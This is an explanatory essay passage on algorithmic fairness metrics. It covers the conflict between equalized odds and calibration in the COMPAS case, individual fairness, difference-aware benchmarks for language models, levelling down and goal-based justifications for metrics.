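The encyclopedia describes the standard behind equalized odds as the same score for people who are *equally likely* to reoffend, but equalized odds compares people by whether they later reoffended, which nobody knows when the tool gives its score. A tool can treat people of equal risk identically and still violate equalized odds. In the example, suppose that A consists of 50 people with an 80 per cent risk and 50 with a 20 per cent risk, while B has 20 people with an 80 per cent risk and 80 with a 5 per cent risk. On average, these risks produce the numbers of reoffenders in the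 example. The tool flags everyone with an 80 per cent risk and nobody else, whatever their group. The false positive rates are still 20 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B, because a larger share of A's non-reoffenders had a high risk.

### Why the metrics conflict

The link between these rates is a short piece of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, v the tool's precision, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate. For a group of n people:

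1. The number who reoffend is np, and the tool correctly flags np(1 − m) of them.
2. A share v of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for each correct one. With 80 per cent precision, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore np(1 − m) × (1 − v)/v.
4. Dividing by n(1 − p), the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

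f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in group B. If the precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the last two factors are too, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. The exception is a tool that never wrongly flags anyone, because both false positive rates are then zero.

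*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. The base rates of reoffending in Broward County were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The identity also gives an idea of how much of the gap ProPublica reported came from the base rates. If COMPAS had matched its overall precision of 61 per cent and its overall false negative rate of 37 per cent in both groups, it would still have wrongly flagged about 42 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 per cent of the white ones. The actual figures were 45 and 23 per cent.

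Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores. No scoring method can satisfy three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of people who reoffend is the same in each group, and that the same holds for people who do not.

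Calibrated scores add up to the number of people in the group who reoffend. Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score of those who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, this equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The result also applies to a panel of human experts, because the proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores. Even if the three conditions (calibration, equal x and equal y) hold only approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

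Kleinberg and colleagues justify each condition as a way of treating comparable people comparably. Calibration lets a judge treat people with the same score alike, whatever their group. The other two conditions are meant to ensure that people whose later behaviour is comparable receive comparable scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these two standards of likeness nearly always conflict. As Westen would have expected, the conflict is between the standards, not within the formal principle that like people should be treated alike.

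### Whether a metric is a tautology

Weerts and colleagues conclude that the notions of equality and fairness become "tautological" unless people reflect explicitly on the goal of a fairness intervention. This is true of the claim that a tool treats like people alike, if the person making it has not said who is alike. But a metric that specifies who is alike can be failed, as when COMPAS did not equalise false positive rates, so it is not a tautology. The impossibility result also shows this, because the fairness conditions could not conflict if every tool satisfied them.

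A metric expresses a descriptive equality, in Westen's sense of sameness by a measure of how things are. A hospital might compare the false positive rates of its scanners in two buildings to find out which machine needs repair, and a gap between them would not be unfair to either building. ProPublica needed a further premise to call the gap in COMPAS unfair, perhaps that people who will not reoffend should run the same risk of a wrong flag whatever their race. That premise is prescriptive and has content, so a reasonable person can reject it, and the data from Broward County could not prove it.

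Some computer scientists make the same distinction. Chouldechova warns that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *What Is Fairness?* (2022) argues, much as Westen does, that people have endless qualities and are never equal in all of them, so equality "is always the result of a normative stipulation". In discussing metrics, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise takes some standard of fairness as given, then considers whether a formula represents that standard consistently.

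The same numbers can support opposite complaints, depending on whether a flag helps or harms the person flagged, which the table of counts does not show. Chouldechova observes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. If Broward County had used COMPAS that way, a wrong flag would have given support to someone who did not need it, and the people with a grievance would have been the reoffenders whom the tool missed. It missed 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of black ones. If a court instead added two years to the sentence of everyone flagged, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

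Metrics of this kind also miss wrongs that do not depend on comparison. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a judge who denies parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case. He satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds because he refuses 100 per cent of prisoners in every group, both those who would reoffend and those who would not. He would fail predictive parity with groups A and B, since 50 per cent of the people he refused in A would reoffend, but only 20 per cent in B. That failure is unrelated to what he did wrong, because if the base rates were equal he would pass this test too, and the prisoners who deserved parole would have the same complaint.

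### Similar people and similar results

Group metrics allow some odd treatment of individuals. A firm could satisfy demographic parity by interviewing the same share of two groups while deliberately choosing unsuitable candidates from one, perhaps to prove that hiring from that group does not work. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had this sort of practice in mind when they proposed, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, that a tool should treat similar individuals similarly, a requirement computer scientists now call individual fairness.

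Their version uses chances instead of fixed decisions. Let M(x) be the chances of each result that the tool gives to person x, let D measure how far apart two sets of chances are, and let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to 1 for people who are entirely different. The tool is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

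For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and the first has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, the second's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent.

This inequality expresses the formal principle that like people should be treated alike, and all of its normative content comes from the distance measure. Two extreme measures show this, and they match the two readings that Westen ruled out early in his argument. If people count as alike whenever they share some feature, every distance is 0 and the tool must treat everyone the same. If they count as alike only when they share every feature, every distance is 1 and the tool may treat people in any way.

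Less extreme distance measures also determine whether a tool counts as fair. If the distance between two people is the difference between their risks, the tool that flags everyone with an 80 per cent risk and nobody with a 20 per cent risk is unfair, because these people are 0.6 apart but their chances of a flag differ by 1. The same tool is fair if the distance is 0 for two people on the same side of a 50 per cent risk and 1 for two people on opposite sides. The first measure reflects a belief that small differences in risk should never produce large differences in treatment, and the second reflects a belief that 50 per cent is a reasonable cutoff for treating people differently.

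Dwork and colleagues assume the distance measure and describe their method as "agnostic" about whether it is correct. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, and want it to be public so that people can criticise and refine it. They call finding one among the most challenging parts of their approach. This seems to me the right way to present a formal definition of fairness, because it makes clear that the moral argument has to be about the choice of measure.

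The distance-based definition of fairness has some content even before a tool's makers decide how to treat anyone. A lender that wants customers with poor credit and one that wants customers with good credit can both satisfy the same distance measure. An employer who has decided only that pay depends on hours is in a similar position.

The inequality covers only half of Aristotle's maxim. It limits how differently a tool may treat similar people but never requires it to treat dissimilar people differently. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a tool that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the inequality. A lender using such a tool would give a bankrupt and a millionaire the same chance of a loan.

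### Treating unlike cases differently

Computer scientists working on language models, the systems behind chatbots, have recently taken up the second half of the maxim. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of questions that test these models for bias and found that 32 gave a model better scores for ignoring differences between social groups. A model could do well on them and still wrongly state, for example, that the American military has the same fitness requirements for men and women. Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognize such differences.

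One fairness benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One legal question asks which group a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to. The options are Reform Jews, Presbyterians and neither, and the right answer is Reform Jews. Models get two scores. The first is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The second is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions where the model distinguished between groups but should not have. A model that always distinguishes, and always picks the right group when there is one, gets 1 on the first score and 0.5 on the second.

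Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests, with scores of at least 0.95, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. The researchers also tried instructing models to distinguish more or less between groups, without specifying when to do so. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered the first score. After such an instruction, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised the first score and lowered the second.

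Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on identical treatment because it is easier. They call this "formal equality", which is confusing here because the formal principle of equality forbids treating unlike cases identically. Their remedy is to have a model decide whether different treatment is warranted before it answers. They tested this on ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, with the four sets of questions that depend on values. It gave the best first score in 28 of the 40 pairings of model and question set.

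The models did badly at the first step, though. A difference was warranted in exactly half of the questions in each set, but GPT-5.6 Luna found one warranted in 97 per cent of the questions about affirmative action and 11 per cent of those about cultural appropriation. Kimi K2.6 found one warranted in almost none of the cultural appropriation questions. The models' answers seem to have depended more on the topic than on the case. In two of the four sets, the final answers also differed little whether the researchers gave a model the correct verdict from the first step or the opposite one.

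Two of the questions show that a correct verdict depends on a norm as well as on facts. One asks whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of black or white Americans among sewing machine operators, and the other asks the same about university and college teachers. The answer key gives "neither" for the first and "black Americans" for the second, because black Americans are underrepresented among the teachers but not among the machine operators. This fact leads to the keyed answers only when combined with the norm that underrepresentation in a desirable occupation calls for a remedy. Someone who opposes affirmative action could know all the employment figures, answer "neither" both times, and get a first score of zero on that set. Wang and colleagues accept this. They distinguish questions of fact from questions of value, hold that anyone who writes questions of value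 must state the values behind the answers, and let users choose the sets whose values they share.

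## Attempts to tie a fairness metric to a stated goal

People who propose fairness metrics can also state the values behind them by naming a goal and showing which metric follows from it. The goal then supplies the standard for deciding who is alike, which Westen said had to come from outside the idea of equality. The main candidate goals are scores that mean the same thing for everyone, equal care about mistakes, a just distribution of benefits, and the repair of existing injustice.

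### Scores that mean the same thing

The philosopher Brian Hedden reviewed eleven statistical measures in 2021 and concluded that fairness requires only calibration within groups. His definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the share of people with a given score who have the predicted outcome must match that score in "each relevant group". For example, calibration means that among defendants with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent of the black defendants and 30 per cent of the white defendants reoffend. Otherwise, Hedden argues, the same score is different evidence about two people because they belong to different groups.

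His argument uses an example with two groups that have no history, each made up of 100 people who happen to be in the same room. Each person carries a weighted coin with its true chance of heads stamped on it. A tool reads the stamp, reports it as the person's score, and flags everyone whose coin has a chance of heads above 50 per cent.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 at 80%, 50 at 20% | 50 at 60%, 50 at 40% |
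| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| People flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 20 of 50 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 20 of 50 = 40% |

The tool fails equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. But nobody in room B seems to have a complaint, because the tool reports each person's exact chance and would give that person the same score in the other room. The example is good evidence that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It is weaker evidence about courts, because a defendant's true risk cannot be observed directly, and people do not end up in poor neighbourhoods the way they end up in a room.

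Hu objected in 2025 that no imperfect score means the same thing for every possible group. For example, people could be divided into those who will reoffend and those who will not. Among those who score 30 per cent, everyone in the first group reoffends and no one in the second does, so only scores of 0 and 100 per cent could be calibrated for both. No court could use that grouping, since nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group, but ordinary groupings raise the same problem. Suppose 200 defendants score 50 per cent, and half of the black defendants and half of the white defendants reoffend. If 60 of the 100 youngest reoffend but only 40 of the 100 oldest do, the score is calibrated by race but not by age. Hedden's definition covers only "relevant" groups, and the idea of equal evidence does not determine which groups those are.

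In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a related measure, base rate tracking, which requires the average score in each group to reflect the group's base rate. If half of one group and a fifth of another reoffend, a tool that gives both groups an average score of 35 per cent is unfair by this measure. Eva relies on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

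The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport screening. Every bag is scanned, although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people regard this as a model of fairness. Eva could reply that scanning every bag does not imply that every passenger is equally risky, since an airport could have accurate scores and choose to ignore them. That reply preserves his measure as a test of scores but leaves open how to treat the people being scored.

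A very crude tool can also satisfy both measures. If the base rate is 50 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in another, a tool that gives everyone their group's base rate as a score is calibrated within groups and tracks the base rates, but it ignores everything about a person except the group. This is consistent with Hedden's view, since he claims only that calibration is necessary, but it shows that fairness requires more than scores that mean the same thing in each group.

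### Equal care about mistakes

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a certain score, whereas fairness usually concerns what she should do. To act on a score, she has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the harm of wrongly flagging someone, M the harm of missing a reoffender, and r a person's risk of reoffending. The expected harm is (1 − r)F if she flags him and rM if she doesn't, so flagging him is better when r is greater than F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 per cent. If a wrong flag is three times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 75 per cent.

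Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants. The difference might mean that someone thought it less serious to wrongly flag a black defendant than a white one, that the data were biased, or that the tool was compounding an earlier injustice. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as its definition.

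Her caution is justified, because a court can weigh mistakes the same way in two groups and still get unequal ratios. Suppose everyone in groups C and D has a risk of either 80 or 20 per cent, and the court flags everyone above 50 per cent. Group C has 50 high-risk people out of 100, so the court wrongly flags 10 people and misses 10. Group D has 20 out of 100, so the court wrongly flags 4 and misses 16. The ratio of wrongful flags to misses is 1 in C and 0.25 in D. To raise D's ratio to 1, the court would have to flag 12 more people in D with a 20 per cent risk, while flagging nobody in C with the same risk. It would then no longer weigh mistakes equally, which was the goal the ratio was meant to serve.

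In 2025 the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argued that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. They use the same ratio and treat a difference in it between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which counts until someone explains the difference. The court in the example could explain it by showing that it used one cutoff for everyone.

Robert Long, another philosopher, argued in 2022 that equal care can require different cutoffs for different groups. If bail is set too high, a poor defendant may lose his job, while a rich one may be barely inconvenienced. If a wrong flag is three times as bad as a miss for members of one group, but only equally bad for members of another, their cutoffs should be 75 and 50 per cent. A defendant with a 60 per cent risk would then be flagged only if he belonged to the second group. Giving everyone's interests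 the same weight leads to different treatment here, as it does with gas masks for people who have no sealed room.

Long's goal has content because it forbids counting the same harm as smaller when it happens to members of one group. It is less clear whether group membership measures harm well enough. The higher cutoff would benefit a rich member of the poorer group but not a poor member of the richer group. If the burden of bail depends on a defendant's money, a court could ask each defendant about his savings.

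Many people in the field think that American law forbids any use of race in tools that predict reoffending. Hellman disagrees, and would let a tool use race to decide which other facts are informative. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better among white defendants than among black ones, so the tool could count it only for white defendants. This would make the tool more accurate overall, and she thinks improving accuracy is the most promising way to make it fairer.

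### From a theory of justice to a metric

Computer scientists often proposed metrics first and looked for a philosophical justification afterwards. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, reverse the order, beginning with a pattern for distributing benefits, such as equality, and a measure of how much each decision benefits a person. Theories of distributive justice usually concern individuals, whereas metrics compare groups. Hertweck and her colleagues connect the two by noting that no real system gives everyone what the theory prescribes, so a fairness metric should test whether departures from the theory fall mainly on some groups.

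| Pattern | What each person should get | What to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | the same benefit as equally deserving people | the average benefit |
| Sufficiency | at least a set minimum | the share of people who reach the minimum |
| Maximin | the worst-off person gets as much as possible | the benefit of the worst-off 5 per cent |

The obvious metric for sufficiency, a minimum average for each group, gives the wrong answer, which shows why the derivation matters. Suppose a person needs five units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people get 5.1 units each and five get nothing, for an average of about 4.8. In another, 95 people get 4.9 units each and five get ten, for an average of about 5.2. Only the second group's average is above the minimum, but 95 of its 100 members will starve.

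Hertweck and colleagues illustrate a problem with maximin by imagining six equally talented workers, in two groups of three, who earn hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60. The worst-off worker earns €10 whether the groups alternate up the pay scale or one group has the three lowest wages, so maximin does not distinguish between the two arrangements. But the second suggests that one group has fewer opportunities. Unlike with the other patterns, an auditor cannot check maximin from a tool's results alone, because they would also need to know whether another feasible tool would have left the worst-off people better off.

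Under another pattern, priority, a benefit has more moral weight the worse off its recipient is. Hertweck and her colleagues leave the metric for this pattern to later work. That metric would presumably have to be a weighted total of benefits rather than an equality between groups.

The derivation is only as good as the judgments that go into it. The rule for equality applies to "equally deserving" people, so someone has to decide who deserves a loan equally and whether a loan benefits a borrower who cannot repay it. On Westen's argument, these judgments give the rule all its content. The method is useful because it makes them explicit. It also shows that supporters of sufficiency have a further choice to make, since they might want the same share of each group to reach the minimum, or might be satisfied if at least 90 per cent of each group does. Hertweck and her colleagues think people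 could reasonably disagree about this.

### Starting from existing injustice

Some writers object to measuring a tool by its distance from an ideal such as equality, sufficiency or maximin. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that this distance does not show how a gap arose, who has a duty to close it, or what closing it would do. Ben Green and Lily Hu made a related point in 2018 about the proofs that fairness metrics conflict, writing that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

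In 2023 the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone proposed a test based on actual disadvantage. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. Suppose a tool for diagnosing heart disease is right about 90 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, in a health system that has long neglected women's symptoms. More data could raise the figure for women to 86 per cent and lower the figure for men to 89. The test supports this change even though a gap would remain, and it gives no reason to equalise the figures by lowering the one for men to 80 per cent.

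Lazar and Stone's view conflicts less with Hedden's argument than it seems to. Hedden's rooms example shows that not every gap is unfair, while Lazar and Stone claim that some gaps are unfair because of their causes.

People who start from existing injustice still have to decide who is alike. Suppose a bank refuses a black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income. The bank can say the applicants are not alike because their incomes differ. A critic can say that lower income is part of what it is to be black in that society, so citing it does not excuse the refusal. The philosopher Fabian Beigang would compare pairs of people who match in everything except race. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can isolate race or sex like this. If a hiring tool favours people who studied mathematics, and society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, they think the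 tool is using sex even if it is never given the applicants' sex. The two sides could agree on every figure in the bank's files and still disagree about which applicants to compare.

It is also unclear how much of a past injustice the user of a tool should repair. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) discusses Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it had considered efficiency and cost, but white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities. He does not think a formula can determine how large a gap is acceptable, because someone can write a definition of fairness to support almost any answer. He thinks the question should be decided through democratic politics.

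### Was equality the goal?

Levelling down, where a tool achieves parity by serving one group worse, is a useful test of what people want from a metric. People whose goal is equality should count it as a success, while people who wanted to help the group the tool was failing should count it as a waste.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients. Suppose 100 black and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and the tool catches 60 of the black patients and 80 of the white ones. Its makers lower the cutoff for black patients until it catches 70, and decide that going further would cause too many false alarms. They can still equalise the rates by raising the cutoff for white patients until the tool catches only 70 of them. Ten more white patients then go without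 a warning, and no black patient gains, because the cutoffs are separate.

A parity metric requires two groups' rates to match but does not specify the level. Programmers usually look for the most accurate tool that satisfies the metric. They lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the tool is least sure about in both groups, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both.

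Losing the warnings would serve a purpose if the hospital could scan only a fixed number of patients, since each scan not given to a white patient could go to a black one. Mittelstadt and his colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when a good is scarce, but they point out that these tools are usually not given information about how much of the good is available. They also accept it as a temporary protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered same-sex marriage.

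The losses can be large. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment, and adjusted the cutoffs of ordinary models for each group to approach equalized odds. The adjustment narrowed gaps between groups but lowered accuracy across the population by 13.3 percentage points. The lowest accuracy for any combination of race and sex also fell by 13.3 points. With a measure that counts people with and without the outcome equally, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively.

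Tomar notes, however, that only 1.7 per cent of the cases where the adjustment narrowed a gap by race or sex stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. An auditor who cared about accuracy would have rejected the others. His results therefore show what a metric allows rather than what careful organisations do.

Helping the worse-served group can move a program further from parity. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested programs that recognise features such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. Existing fairness methods lowered accuracy for both sexes. They then generated extra training images to improve results for the sex a program served worse. In one test, that sex's accuracy rose from 85.68 to 85.93 per cent and overall accuracy rose too, but the gap between the sexes in the share of features correctly detected grew from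 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. The gain was small, but a supporter of parity would have to count the new program as less fair.

The same problem arose in a 2022 settlement, in which Meta agreed with the US Department of Justice to make the audience for each housing advertisement resemble the audience eligible to see it. The settlement measures the difference by the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another. If men and women should each get half of the showings, and an advertisement appears 600 times to women and 400 times to men, the difference is 10 per cent. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could comply by reducing showings. If it cut women's showings to 400, the difference would be zero, but no additional men would see the advertisement. Meta could also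 comply by showing it repeatedly to the same men, because the settlement counts showings rather than people.

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running the same advertisements with and without it. The system brought the audiences closer to the target, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. They then tried dividing the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. If the purpose of the settlement was access to housing, their method served that purpose better than Meta's system.

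Mittelstadt and his colleagues would replace parity with a minimum rate for every group, such as catching at least 70 per cent of cancers. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that lets users set such a minimum. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet it, so programmers have no reason to level down. For the same gap between groups, though, a minimum usually gives lower overall accuracy than a parity rule. A minimum also turns a comparative claim into a noncomparative one, since black patients can complain that the tool catches only 60 per cent of their cancers whatever it does for white patients. But it gives them no complaint if the tool catches 70 per cent of their cancers and 95 per cent of white patients', a gap many people would want explained.

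### What each person is owed

Some complaints about predictive tools need no comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lending tool whose training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The tool learns to count the name against applicants, and a new Jamila with good finances can object that its assessment of her is inaccurate. Her objection does not depend on how often the tool makes errors about other groups.

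It is hard to say how much accuracy Jamila is owed, since no tool is right about everyone. Kathleen Creel and Hellman do not think an arbitrary mistake of this kind is a moral problem by itself. It becomes one if every lender uses the same tool, or tools with the same flaw in their data, so that she cannot borrow anywhere. On this view, she is owed access to credit, and accuracy matters because mistakes can deprive her of it.

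How accurate a tool must be also depends on what is at stake. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS misclassified 36 per cent of black defendants and 33 per cent of white ones, if a flag is treated as a prediction of reoffending. These rates are nearly equal, but a person could reasonably think that a tool that is wrong a third of the time should not help decide who stays in jail.

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses this thought to argue against neat definitions. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. People might still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge. A metric that compares groups cannot capture these objections, because they are about what the state owes any defendant.

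He finds the same problem in hiring. Companies that sell applicant-screening software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video tool gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf behind him. Narayanan has called such products elaborate random number generators. A tool that chose at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, since every applicant would have the same chance.

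Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their goals first and derive a policy afterwards. He relies on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how they rank values such as freedom and security only by choosing between particular policies. If Lindblom is right, someone who begins by choosing between equality and sufficiency in the abstract may later dislike the tool that results. This is a good objection to choosing a metric once and for all, but it does not show that she needs no standard, because she must have some reason for disliking the tool. Westen could answer Burton's account of legal reasoning in the same way.

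Narayanan praises a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that shows how to approach a standard in this way. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers suggested that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so a defendant would need to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such defendants. Their survey gives a rough value for the harm of wrongly flagging someone, and the cutoff based on that value would be too high for the tools to justify detaining anyone from any group.

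### A gap as a reason to ask questions

Several of these critics still defend metrics as evidence. Narayanan and his co-authors hold that metrics are "at best diagnostics". They can alert people to discrimination but should never be constraints that a tool must satisfy. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider a gap a helpful warning, and cite the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A metric used this way does not have to define fairness. A follower of Hedden, a follower of Long and a critic of pretrial detention could all ask the court to explain the same gap, although they would accept different explanations.

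This use of metrics has had practical results. Narayanan mentions that British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many residents of poorer neighbourhoods. Comparisons can also show how people use a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when judges could depart from a tool's bail recommendations, they were more likely to override them and impose cash bail if the defendant was black. Nobody could have learned this from one defendant's file, because any single decision might have had a good reason.

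A gap is good evidence of unfairness only if a fair system would be unlikely to produce it. The unequal error rates in the two rooms are therefore weak evidence. Much of the gap in false positives that ProPublica reported is also weak evidence, because the different base rates account for most of it. The next question is whether the base rates are accurate.

Some gaps and changes are also just noise. When Tomar hid some of the race and sex labels from the programs that his audit compared, the audit recommended a different method in 37 per cent of cases. But the recommendation changed more often, in 54 per cent of cases, when he kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random sample. He proposes that auditors publish such a baseline beside every rate, so that readers can tell whether the rate is higher than noise alone would produce.

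Someone must also be able to ask for the explanation. Meta pays an outside reviewer, whom the Department of Justice must approve, to check its compliance with the settlement. The reviewer recalculates the differences using totals that Meta supplies, but is not told what the advertisements cost and runs no test advertisements. It can therefore confirm that a gap has closed without learning whether more people saw the housing on offer.
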